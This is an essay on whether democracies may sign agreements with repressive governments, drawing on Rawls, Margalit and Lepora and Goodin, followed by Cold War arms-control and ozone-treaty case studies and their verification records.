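A democracy that signs a treaty with a repressive government is responsible for its own conduct, whatever the other side's standing. China may have such a government, if the UN assessment of Xinjiang is right, and democracies deal with many others. Refusing every agreement with them would rule out truces and prisoner exchanges, but some agreements could help a dictator catch his critics.

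### What Rawls permits

Rawls writes that liberal and decent peoples "simply do not tolerate outlaw states" (p. 81). Their long-run aim is to bring such states into the Society of Peoples (p. 93). He suggests that they set up a common forum, perhaps within the United Nations, to expose outlaw states' abuses. He doubts that criticism alone will work, but leaves it to political judgement whether to refuse aid and cooperation as well. He therefore permits democracies to refuse an agreement but does not require them to.

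In a footnote, Rawls imagines a developed society resembling the Aztecs (pp. 93–94). It threatens no law-abiding neighbour, but it enslaves its own lower class and keeps the younger slaves for human sacrifice. Rawls says that others must make it realise that it cannot take part in a system of cooperation without honouring human rights. This seems to rule out a trade pact with the slaveholders, but less clearly a ceasefire, which requires much less cooperation.

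A benevolent absolutism, such as the country whose monarch consults nobody, is an easier case. Rawls lets it defend its territory (p. 92), so presumably it can also agree with its neighbours on where the border runs, though he does not say so. His discussion of outlaws, absolutisms and burdened societies gives no rule about treaties with them, and his principle that treaties bind is about peoples.

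Two remarks suggest that he would allow some agreements even with outlaw states. He says the United States owed the Japanese people an offer of negotiations in 1945, although militarists ruled Japan, because a present enemy must be seen as a future associate in a just peace (p. 101). He also wants democracies to keep some nuclear weapons to deter outlaw states and stop them from getting their own. He leaves the method to experts (p. 9), and it could include an arms treaty. He gives no test for telling acceptable agreements from shameful ones.

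### Margalit's rotten compromises

The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit proposed a test for such agreements in lectures published as *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace* (2006), which he expanded into the book *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010). He calls a compromise rotten if it establishes or maintains an inhuman regime, one that systematically combines cruelty with humiliation. By humiliation he means treating human beings as if they were not human. In his view, such a regime attacks morality itself, because morality depends on the idea that all people share a common humanity.

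Margalit, a founder of the Israeli movement Peace Now, is otherwise very willing to compromise. He thinks peace can be justified without being just, and that a country may permanently give up a fair claim to territory to secure peace. In a 2009 talk about the book, he said that even shabby compromises are sometimes acceptable and only the small class of rotten ones must be avoided "come what may".

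Margalit's most famous example fits the definition awkwardly. At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France agreed that Germany could take the Sudetenland, a German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. Margalit imagines that Walther Rathenau, a respected statesman of the democratic Weimar Republic, had asked for the same land, arguing that its inhabitants had a right to self-determination. That argument might have been mistaken, but it would not have been rotten. Margalit concludes that the Munich agreement was rotten because Hitler was the other party. He calls Hitler's evil "radical" because Nazi racism rejected the idea of a shared humanity.

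The United States Constitution is the opposite case, since admirable people signed it but its terms were the problem. It protected the import of slaves until 1808 and required free states to return slaves who had escaped. In his lectures, Margalit was cautious about judging it. He thought the Union had probably done more to undermine slavery than to maintain it, and asked whether the framers could have believed in good faith that it would end slavery within a generation. He set that limit because he held that nobody may sacrifice the whole lives of some people to benefit those who come later. By 2009 he judged the Constitution more harshly, calling its acceptance of slavery a cockroach in the soup, which ruins the whole bowl, rather than a fly in the ointment. Paul Starr points out in *Cockroaches and Compromise* that, by this strict standard, a single rotten provision makes the entire agreement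 unjustified.

### The alliance with Stalin

Britain allied with the Soviet Union in June 1941, when Stalin had killed far more people than Hitler had. By Margalit's count, quoted in a 2010 review in The New York Review of Books, about six million had died in the famine of 1932–1933 and 700,000 in the Great Purge. The alliance helped an inhuman regime survive, but Margalit defends it because, he argues, Soviet communism kept a moral vision for all humanity, though in a perverse form, and Nazism had no such vision.

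The reviewer disagreed about communism. Lenin had described the rich as vermin and ordered public hangings of kulaks, the better-off peasants, so he too denied some people the protection of morality. On this view, Churchill chose correctly between two radical evils.

One can defend the alliance without deciding which doctrine was worse. In his lectures, Margalit admits that "come what may" is an overstatement, because one may accept a rotten compromise if it prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation. In 1941, the consequences of a German victory mattered more than how many people each dictator had already killed. Rawls notes that Hitler planned a war of destruction against the Slavic peoples that would leave any survivors as serfs (p. 99). Many of Stalin's own victims would have been worse off if Britain had refused to help him.

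Margalit condemns the Yalta agreement, which Britain and the United States made with Stalin in February 1945. They accepted his rule over Eastern Europe, and the agreement led to the forced return of more than two million people to the Soviet Union. Some had collaborated with the Nazis, but most were Soviet soldiers whom the Germans had captured, and some had never been Soviet citizens. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, argued that the forced returns were necessary to bring Allied prisoners home safely and to stay on good terms with Moscow. Margalit found no evidence that the Soviets had threatened reprisals or that a refusal would have ended the alliance.

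The complaint about the returns is the stronger of these two complaints about Yalta. Soviet troops already occupied Poland, so the Western Allies could withhold their approval but could not free the country by refusing to sign. But the returns depended on British and American soldiers, who rounded people up and handed them over.

### Degrees of complicity

Margalit sorts agreements into rotten and not rotten, but a democracy can also be slightly or heavily involved in another government's wrongs. *On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2013) offers a way to measure the degree of involvement. Chiara Lepora is a doctor who worked for the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières, and Robert Goodin is a philosopher. According to a review in *Ethics & International Affairs* (2013), their book begins with a young soldier who asked Lepora, after a medical talk in a war-torn country,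 whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes, and later wondered whether her answer had made her complicit.

Lepora and Goodin's 2017 summary of the book defines complicity as contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. Two governments that plan and carry out a kidnapping together are more than complicit, since both are kidnappers. A government that merely ignores a wrong may be less than complicit if its silence makes no difference to what happens.

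How much blame a contributor deserves depends on four things, which Lepora and Goodin separate carefully:

- how bad the wrong is;
- whether the contributor acted voluntarily, and knew or should have known both that it was contributing and that the act was wrong;
- how much it contributed;
- how far it shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

A contribution is greater if the wrong could not have happened without it, if it is close to the wrong in the chain of events, and if nobody can reverse it.

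*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary, gives the formula as blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose). Suppose a democracy sells a dictator cameras that it knows his police will use against protesters, and each factor is scored from 0 to 1. If responsibility is 1, badness 0.8, contribution 0.5 and shared purpose 0, the blame is 0.4. If the seller also wanted the protesters caught, shared purpose might be 0.3, raising the blame to 0.7. If the seller was under so much duress that its responsibility was 0, it would deserve no blame. Nobody can measure these quantities so exactly, but the formula shows that a democracy cannot excuse itself just by saying that it disapproved of what the police did.

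The blame for complicity must be weighed against the good that the act achieves. Oskar Schindler did business with Nazis and contributed to their war effort, but he saved more than 1,000 Jews. Lepora and Goodin conclude that complicity "may be the best thing to do in a bad situation". A reviewer of their book expects some readers to find this too permissive, but their main demand is that people notice early that they have something to justify.

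### Four questions to ask before signing

These arguments suggest four questions about any proposed agreement:

1. Does it strengthen the regime's hold on its people?
2. Does compliance require repression?
3. Does it confer approval beyond the subject agreed?
4. Would refusal leave the victims better off?

Almost any successful agreement helps a government a little by making it look competent. Weapons, surveillance equipment and intelligence about exiles help it much more directly. The answer to the first question is therefore a matter of degree. The democracy is responsible for effects it should have foreseen as well as those it intended.

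A yes to the second question is almost enough on its own to make signing wrong. Complying with the Constitution's clause on escaped slaves meant seizing them, so the more faithfully the states complied, the more people suffered. A limit on dangerous AI research would raise the same problem if a government could enforce it only by reading every scientist's private messages.

Some recognition is unavoidable, because negotiating with a government means acknowledging that it exists. Margalit says that accepting an enemy as a negotiating partner can be harder than any later concession, and gives the example of Spain and the armed Basque separatists of ETA. But a treaty on fishing does not need a preamble that praises the other government's courts, or a promise to stop criticising its prisons. If the answer to the third question is bad, a democracy can often correct it by deleting such passages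 from the agreement.

The fourth question is how signing compares with what would actually happen otherwise. The victims may include foreigners, as at Munich, where the four powers did not let the Czechoslovak representatives who came take part. Margalit thinks most rotten compromises harm a third party. His limit of one generation also applies here, so a democracy cannot justify helping a regime oppress people now by predicting that their grandchildren will be free. But if refusing would leave the victims much worse off, that can outweigh bad answers to the other questions, as it did in 1941.

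### A hotline and an extradition treaty

A hotline between two nuclear-armed governments does well on all four questions. Their leaders can use it to explain a missile test or a radar fault before the other side retaliates. It gives the police no new power, and keeping the agreement requires only technicians, translators and someone to answer calls. It acknowledges that the other government controls its missiles, which is true whether or not anyone approves of how it gained that control. The hotline might help the regime survive by preventing a war that would destroy it. But such a war would also kill the people the regime oppresses, so refusing the hotline would do them no good.

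An extradition treaty obliges each government to hand over people whom the other wants to put on trial. If a democracy signs one with a repressive government, the regime may be able to reach critics who have fled abroad, and exiles who fear arrest may fall silent even if nobody requests their return. The democracy's police would have to arrest the fugitive and put him on the plane. By Lepora and Goodin's measures, this is a very large contribution to whatever the regime then does to him, since it could not have punished him without that help and the democracy cannot get him back. By signing, the democracy also implies that the regime's courts are fit to try him.

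The fourth question is harder because repressive countries also have ordinary criminals. Refusing to extradite a man who swindled pensioners and fled with their savings leaves his victims worse off. Democracies therefore often exclude political offences from extradition, require that the act be a crime in both countries, and let their own courts block a request. These exceptions help, but a government can charge a dissident with tax fraud, and a suspect facing a genuine fraud charge may still be tortured. In *Liu v. Poland* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights stopped Poland from extraditing a Taiwanese man to China on fraud charges because it found he would face a real risk of ill-treatment in detention. A democracy can cooperate with less risk by sharing evidence in particular cases or prosecuting the suspect itself.

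### Are the questions too strict when survival is at stake?

A government facing destruction may feel that it has to set such scruples aside. At his 2009 talk, Margalit was asked about deals with Iran and North Korea in a nuclear age. He replied that a deal with an inhuman regime might be permissible if its weapons amounted to coercion, but that without coercion "you don't make a deal". (He did not think Iran's government was inhuman in his sense, but he feared it was becoming so. Carnegie Council's *Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, a reflection on the Iran nuclear deal, also judged it oppressive but not inhuman.) Taken literally, Margalit's reply would forbid a hotline with a nuclear-armed tyranny that had not threatened anybody. His own definition is a better guide because it would allow the hotline, which neither establishes nor maintains the tyranny.

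Some agreements help a tyranny but may still be necessary. *Political Compromise and Dirty Hands* (2022) calls compromises "dirty" when people ought to make them despite the wrong involved. Rawls's account of war supports this idea, since he thinks Britain could arguably bomb German cities while it stood alone against Hitler, although this meant attacking civilians (p. 98). It would be strange to allow that and forbid an alliance with Stalin for the same purpose. But Rawls requires the bombing to do substantial good, and he keeps the ban on torturing prisoners of war even in such an emergency. By the same reasoning, a desperate democracy might send a repressive ally trucks and food but still refuse to return the ally's exiles.

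Leaders can also be wrong about what survival requires. Eden had very little evidence when he defended the forced returns as necessary. In 1956, as prime minister, he called Egypt's president Nasser "Mussolini on the Nile" for nationalising the Suez Canal, and went to war. Fear of a dictator led him to misjudge both cases, conceding too much in the first and too little in the second. So a claim that an agreement is necessary for survival needs evidence that other people can examine.

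### Injustice on the democratic side

A critic may find the four questions self-righteous, because they assume that the other government is the one doing wrong. Rawls gives this complaint some support. He says that a liberal society that fights for wealth or empire becomes an outlaw state itself (p. 91), and he calls the American bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki a very grave wrong (p. 95). But he rejects the idea that nobody may blame anyone because everyone is guilty (p. 103), and one side may be much guiltier than the other.

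The remedy is to ask the same questions about both parties. A treaty that gave a democracy cheap minerals from mines where prisoners work would benefit its consumers while harming the prisoners, and the democracy would share the regime's aim of keeping the mines open. Extradition can also be wrong when the state requesting it is a democracy. In *Soering v. United Kingdom* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain could not send a young German murder suspect to Virginia, where he might spend years on death row. Britain extradited him only after the American authorities promised not to try him on a capital charge.

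## How did past safety and arms agreements with one-party states work?

Between 1963 and 1987 the United States and its allies signed agreements with the Soviet Union, where the Communist Party allowed no rivals. Rawls would hardly have called the Soviet government decent, since it imprisoned dissidents and invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1979. China took no part in writing most of these agreements, denounced one, and later joined two. Six cases follow, five about weapons and military accidents and one about the ozone layer.

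### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters took almost twelve hours to reach President Kennedy. FAS's *Hot Line Agreements* recounts that the United States had proposed a faster communications link that April, and that the Soviet Union had proposed one in July, but only as part of a programme of general disarmament. After the crisis the United States proposed the link again, this time as a stand-alone measure, and the two governments signed a memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963.

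The *Memorandum of Understanding* (FAS, 1963) required the US and Soviet governments each to keep their end of the hotline working and deliver messages promptly to their leader. Operators exchange test messages every hour, so either side would notice quickly if the other stopped answering. The agreement did not limit any weapons, and Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward".

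The Moscow-Washington hotline opened on 30 August 1963, using teleprinters rather than telephones. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, Washington used it to explain the movements of American ships in the Mediterranean, and both leaders used it again during the 1973 war. The two governments agreed to modernise it in 1971, 1984 and 1988. In TASS's *Hotline between Moscow and Washington remains in place*, the Kremlin's spokesman says the channel still exists but that the Biden administration made almost no use of it.

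The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea dealt with dangerous behaviour by Soviet and American crews, who had been bumping each other's ships, buzzing them with aircraft and rehearsing attacks on them. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after several low passes over an American aircraft carrier, and its whole crew died. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States had proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Navy officials from both countries negotiated the text in Moscow and Washington, and the US Navy secretary and the Soviet navy's commander signed it on 25 May 1972.

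The agreement requires crews to keep clear of the other navy's formations and forbids them to simulate attacks, drop objects near ships or shine lights onto a ship's bridge. It does not limit the size of either fleet. There are no inspections, because the crew on the receiving end sees the violation. Complaints go through naval attachés, and delegations meet once a year to discuss them. The first meeting led to a protocol in 1973 that extended the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships.

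Pedrozo (2012) writes in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* that incidents between American and Soviet ships fell from a hundred a year to forty within two years. During the 1973 war, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. But in February 1988, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea, in waters that Moscow claimed. The governments disagreed about the right of warships to pass through such waters until they published a common interpretation of the law in 1989.

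*We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler 2022) describes a harder test of the Incidents at Sea agreement. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet forces of harassing the USS *Harlan County* eight times while the landing ship was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. American officials considered postponing the agreement's annual review, due in Moscow in May. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the review was the place to seek redress, and that postponing it might let Moscow claim a breach and insist on renegotiating the agreement. The Americans attended but declined the usual excursions, and their hosts repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

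The meetings also changed behaviour on both sides. The US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said in 1983 that the Soviets had stopped certain kinds of harassment after the Americans raised them, and that American pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers. The U.S. Naval Institute quotes an American diplomat who heard a Soviet admiral admit that one of his pilots had broken the rules and say that the pilot would be punished. The admiral probably could not have admitted this if the meetings had been public.

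### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty in ten days, from 15 to 25 July 1963, after years of failed talks. They worked largely from a Western draft from the previous year. According to *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, the three foreign ministers signed it in Moscow on 5 August, the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it entered into force on 10 October.

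The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Earlier talks had stalled over inspections. ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016) explains that Washington and London wanted inspectors on Soviet territory, while Moscow would accept only instruments outside a country's borders. Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* adds that Moscow wanted to sign first and discuss verification later. Underground tests were hard to verify because a small one could look like an earthquake on a distant seismometer. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* says that negotiators removed the need for inspections by leaving underground tests out.

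The treaty has no provisions for verification. Each country relied on its own aircraft, which collected radioactive dust, and on its satellites and underwater microphones. These methods reliably detected large explosions in the open. All three countries stopped testing where the treaty prohibited it, although underground explosions sometimes released radioactive debris into the air. In January 1965, debris from a Soviet explosion in Kazakhstan drifted over Japan, and the United States complained. The treaty did much for public health but little for disarmament, as both superpowers carried out hundreds more tests underground.

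China denounced the test ban treaty as an attempt to protect a nuclear monopoly. On 31 July 1963 it called for the destruction of all nuclear weapons and for a conference of the world's heads of government (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*). When it tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, it called the treaty "a big fraud" that would tie the hands of peace-loving countries (statement reproduced in Wilson Center 1964).

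China had some grounds for suspicion about the treaty. An American assessment in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* predicted that Khrushchev would gather as many signatures as possible to isolate China. Kennedy also told his negotiator, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese nuclear programme or accept American action against it. But China's alternative, complete disarmament, had no chance of early agreement, and China went on testing in the atmosphere until 1980, exposing children in neighbouring countries to fallout.

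### SALT I and the ABM Treaty

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969, and Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. American and Soviet delegations wrote both texts, and Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger settled many of the hardest points privately.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The reasoning was that a country would build more missiles if it expected them to be intercepted. The other agreement, which was to last five years, froze the number of long-range missile launchers. It left the Soviet Union with more launchers, roughly 1,600 on land against 1,054 for the United States. The United States accepted this partly because its missiles were more accurate and could carry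 more warheads.

Under the SALT agreements, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union admitted inspectors. Each monitored the other by "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or hide weapons from it. A joint commission discussed anything suspicious. Satellite images could be used to count silos and submarines but did not show how many warheads a missile carried. The agreements therefore limited launchers, and both countries fitted several warheads to a single missile.

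In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because a radar deep inside the country could help guide interceptors. The Krasnoyarsk radar was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and pointed across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, and complained about American radars in Greenland and Britain. In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the treaty, and the government dismantled it.

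Remote observation caught the violation before the radar was working, but the Soviet Union did not admit it for six years, until a reforming leadership was in power. The United States stayed in the treaty during the dispute. It left later, when Russia was complying and George W. Bush wanted a national missile defence. Bush gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. The treaty allowed the withdrawal, but Russia still lost the limit on American defences.

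### The Biological Weapons Convention

Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968. Nixon renounced American biological weapons in November 1969, and in 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand that the same treaty cover chemical weapons. The two countries then submitted identical drafts to the disarmament conference in Geneva. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. China joined in 1984.

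Members of the Biological Weapons Convention may not develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. They may keep small amounts for purposes such as making vaccines. A government that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The convention has no inspectors. The same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and satellite images cannot show which it is being used for.

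The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that held the treaty's official documents, broke it on an enormous scale. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Biopreparat and military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues never believed the Americans had really ended their own biological weapons programme.

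In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. After the Soviet collapse, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) traced where the victims had been during the day. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from a military laboratory, and the strip matched the wind direction on a single day, 2 April. A microbiologist who defected in 1989 gave Western governments detailed evidence about Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

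Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits soon stopped amid disputes over access. In 2001 the objection to inspections came from a democracy, when the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added them for all members. It argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

### The INF Treaty

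Ronald Reagan proposed in November 1981 that both sides give up their intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused and walked out of the talks in 1983, after new American missiles began to arrive in Europe. Mikhail Gorbachev eventually accepted the idea and extended it to shorter-range missiles. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987.

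The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. By 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846. Since neither side could keep any, inspectors needed to find only one missile to establish a violation, rather than count them all as they would have under a numerical limit.

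In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the Soviet government accepted inspections on its territory, which it had refused in 1963. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations. Inspectors checked the lists, watched the missiles being crushed, burned or blown up, and could demand visits at short notice. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. The Americans at Votkinsk could X-ray large containers leaving the factory, because a long-range missile that the treaty allowed had a stage resembling part of the banned SS-20.

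These inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied the charge and in January 2019 displayed the missile's container, saying the missile's range was only 480 kilometres. Foreign officers could learn little about the range from an empty container. Russia also argued that American launchers in Romania, built for missile defence, could fire banned missiles. NATO's members backed the American finding. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019, partly because of the violation and partly because China, which had never joined the treaty, could build such missiles without limit.

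The Soviet Union was a one-party state when it accepted this treaty, and most of the destruction took place before the Soviet state collapsed. The alleged breach came under a Russian government that held elections, though by then they were hardly competitive. The case is therefore weak evidence that moving away from one-party rule makes a country more reliable.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from skin cancer. Governments negotiated it through the United Nations Environment Programme and adopted it on 16 September 1987. The United States and the Nordic countries wanted deep cuts, but the European Community resisted.

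The Soviet Union obtained a clause in the Montreal Protocol that let countries include in the baseline for their cuts, within limits, the output of factories they were already building under a national plan. The treaty did not require it to give up its five-year plans. China attended the talks but did not sign. It joined in June 1991, after a London conference created a fund to help poorer countries replace ozone-depleting chemicals. China and India had pressed for that help, so China had helped shape the rule it accepted.

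The first version of the Montreal Protocol required countries to halve their use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and later amendments banned them. Rich countries had until 1996 and poorer ones until 2010. Members report their own production and trade, and a committee follows up on missed targets. Russia told the other members in 1995 that it could not meet its deadline. They gave it more time instead of expelling it, and foreign donors paid to close its factories, which stopped making CFCs in 2000.

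Self-reporting would have missed the most serious known breach of the Montreal Protocol, which scientists detected by measuring CFCs in the air around the world. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that annual emissions of CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes after 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production.

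To find the source, Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used measurements from stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. CFC-11 concentrations jumped whenever the wind had crossed polluting areas. The team used the size of the jumps and wind records in four computer models to estimate where the gas had come from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise, but few stations were located where they could detect the source of the rest.

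Chinese foam makers had meanwhile told the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning group, that they used the banned chemical because it was cheaper. The Chinese government inspected factories, closed illegal producers and tightened its monitoring. In 2021 Sunyoung Park and colleagues reported that eastern China's emissions had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, below the average for 2008–2012, and Montzka and colleagues found a matching drop in global emissions. No evidence showed that the government had ordered the breach. It seems to have failed to control private firms, a problem that, unlike the one Biopreparat posed, more policing could fix.

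### Why did some agreements hold better than others?

The Soviet Union largely kept the test ban and flouted the Biological Weapons Convention, though neither had inspectors, so inspection alone does not explain the record. Outsiders can measure fallout from a bomb tested in the open without anybody's permission, because it reaches other countries, as CFC-11 does. They can also see a radar the size of Krasnoyarsk from orbit. They cannot detect an anthrax culture in either of these ways, and for activities like that a government has to let foreigners in or other countries have to take its word. The INF Treaty held up well while inspectors were present, but they could have done little about a missile tested at a site the treaty did not let them visit.

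Early detection also matters more for some limits than for others. The other members could let Russia miss its ozone deadline by a few years, because the damage builds up slowly. The six years of argument about Krasnoyarsk were tolerable because one unfinished radar did not change the balance of power. A hidden stock of weaponised smallpox could have killed millions before a dispute about it was resolved.

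The two sides must also want the rule to work. Neither navy wanted a collision to start a war, and a country that sabotaged the hotline would have lost the use of it too. Pedrozo, a former American naval lawyer, thought that the United States and China lacked this common interest. The Soviet Union had wanted its navy to sail freely near other countries, whereas China claims a right to restrict foreign surveillance in waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. Pedrozo also pointed out that an agreement between navies would not have covered the two Chinese cargo ships that tried to snag the cable of an American surveillance vessel, the *Impeccable*, in March 2009. This second point is weaker, since negotiators could write a rule to cover cargo ships and fishing boats. The American and Chinese defence ministries signed rules of behaviour for encounters at sea in 2014, but these did not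 settle what surveillance the law allows.

Reciprocity took different forms. Both navies changed their habits at sea. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, but both countries ended with none of the missiles it covered. The test ban was less even-handed, as China had complained. China did not accept the ban but did accept the ozone rules, partly because richer countries paid some of the cost.

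None of these agreements required a one-party state to hold elections or free its critics. The INF Treaty came closest to interfering in domestic affairs, because it put foreign inspectors outside a secret factory, but it set no conditions on who governed the country. In 1974 the US Congress did demand a domestic change, in a law that tied normal trade terms to free emigration, and the Soviet Union rejected the trade agreement. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to 13,000 in 1975, then rose above 50,000 in 1979. The law may have helped in the longer run, or other pressures may have caused the rise. Arms talks continued throughout, since nobody had made them depend on emigration.

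Historians remember treaties that succeeded or failed dramatically, so these famous agreements may not be typical. Statistical studies of many treaties are a better guide to how often one-party states comply with them.

### Objections to signing with a communist government

Many Americans thought communists would cheat, and they had a recent example. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had paused nuclear testing in 1958 without a treaty, and the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with little warning. Two years later the physicist Edward Teller told the Senate that the test ban would damage American security, partly because it would prevent tests that might be needed for missile defence. Senator Barry Goldwater wanted the treaty to wait until Soviet weapons and military personnel had left Cuba.

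In a speech in June 1963, Kennedy said that even the most hostile nations will keep treaties that are in their own interest. His administration promised the Senate that it would continue underground tests, stay ready to resume tests in the air, and improve its means of detection, so the test ban did not depend on trusting Khrushchev. If the Soviet Union cheated, the United States would soon know and could catch up. This argument was convincing for the test ban, but it would have been much less so for the Biological Weapons Convention, because the United States would not soon have known about cheating and could not have caught up.

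In 1988 conservative campaigners against the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty compared Reagan with Neville Chamberlain, who had signed the Munich agreement. One of them, Howard Phillips, called Reagan a useful idiot for Soviet propaganda. Reagan himself had said in 1981 that Soviet leaders reserved the right to lie and cheat. He answered critics by repeating a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify", and pointing to the treaty's inspections. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5.

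The Soviet dissident Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who had helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb, warned in 1973 against better relations that left the Soviet Union a closed country. He argued that a government that hides its affairs from its own people is also a danger to its neighbours. Kissinger replied in 1974 that avoiding nuclear war was itself a moral duty and could not wait for the Soviet system to change.

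Sakharov was right that secrecy makes cheating easier, as the Soviet Union's covert bioweapons program, Biopreparat, and the 1979 anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk showed. In a country with a free press, reporters would have been at the hospital within days of the leak. But Sakharov did not oppose arms control, and had encouraged Soviet officials to accept a partial test ban. His argument supports choosing limits that outsiders can check and pressing for openness more than it supports refusing to sign agreements.

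Some critics objected that agreements raised the other side's status. Pedrozo noted that the agreement on incidents at sea had raised the Soviet navy's prestige, and opposed recognising China's navy as an equal in the same way. This is a real drawback if the recognition helps a government at home, but it seems small compared with a collision between warships. Governments have also found ways to reduce it. In July 1963, negotiators argued over whether regimes that one side did not recognise could ratify the test ban, according to records listed by the Office of the Historian. They let countries sign in Washington, London or Moscow. East Germany signed in Moscow, and the United States could benefit from its promise without recognising its government.

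### Can a treaty work without being legitimate?

In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union secretly agreed to divide Poland and other countries between them. Both largely kept the agreement for almost two years, until Germany invaded the Soviet Union. The agreement served a clear common interest and was easy to verify, but it was a crime against the people of those countries. Compliance with a treaty therefore cannot show that the treaty is just or that the states that made it had a right to do so.

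A breach does not show that an agreement was unjustified, either. The Soviet Union helped write the ban on biological weapons and secretly made anthrax, but this did not make the ban less justified. Soviet cheating does weaken the claim that the Soviet government was an equal partner in Rawls's sense, one that keeps fair terms even when it could gain by breaking them. The agreements that lasted are also weak evidence for that claim, because a state acting only in its own interest would have kept most of them.

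These treaties bound Soviet citizens, who never voted on any of them. After 1991 an elected Russian government took over the ABM and INF treaties and kept observing them, and Yeltsin condemned the germ weapons. This fits the view that a new government has good reason to keep a limit on dangerous weapons even if its predecessor had no mandate. But it is only modest evidence for that view, because Russia also wanted to inherit the Soviet Union's rank and Security Council seat, and could hardly claim these while rejecting Soviet duties.

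The cases provide more evidence about the effect of helping to write the rules. China treated the test ban as a rule others had written for it, and ignored it. It accepted the ozone rules after helping to change them, and when foreign scientists found the CFC-11 emissions, its government acted. Much else changed between 1963 and 2019, including China's wealth and its relations with the West, but a government that has helped to write a rule still finds it harder to dismiss that rule as a fraud.

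### US-Russian arms control in late 2026

No treaty now limits American or Russian nuclear arsenals. The last one, New START, expired on 5 February 2026 (Sobhan 2026, *New START*). It allowed each side 1,550 strategic warheads and 700 launchers in service (Arms Control Association, *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*). Its inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. During earlier gaps between treaties, the two countries were already negotiating a successor (VCDNP, *End of New START*).

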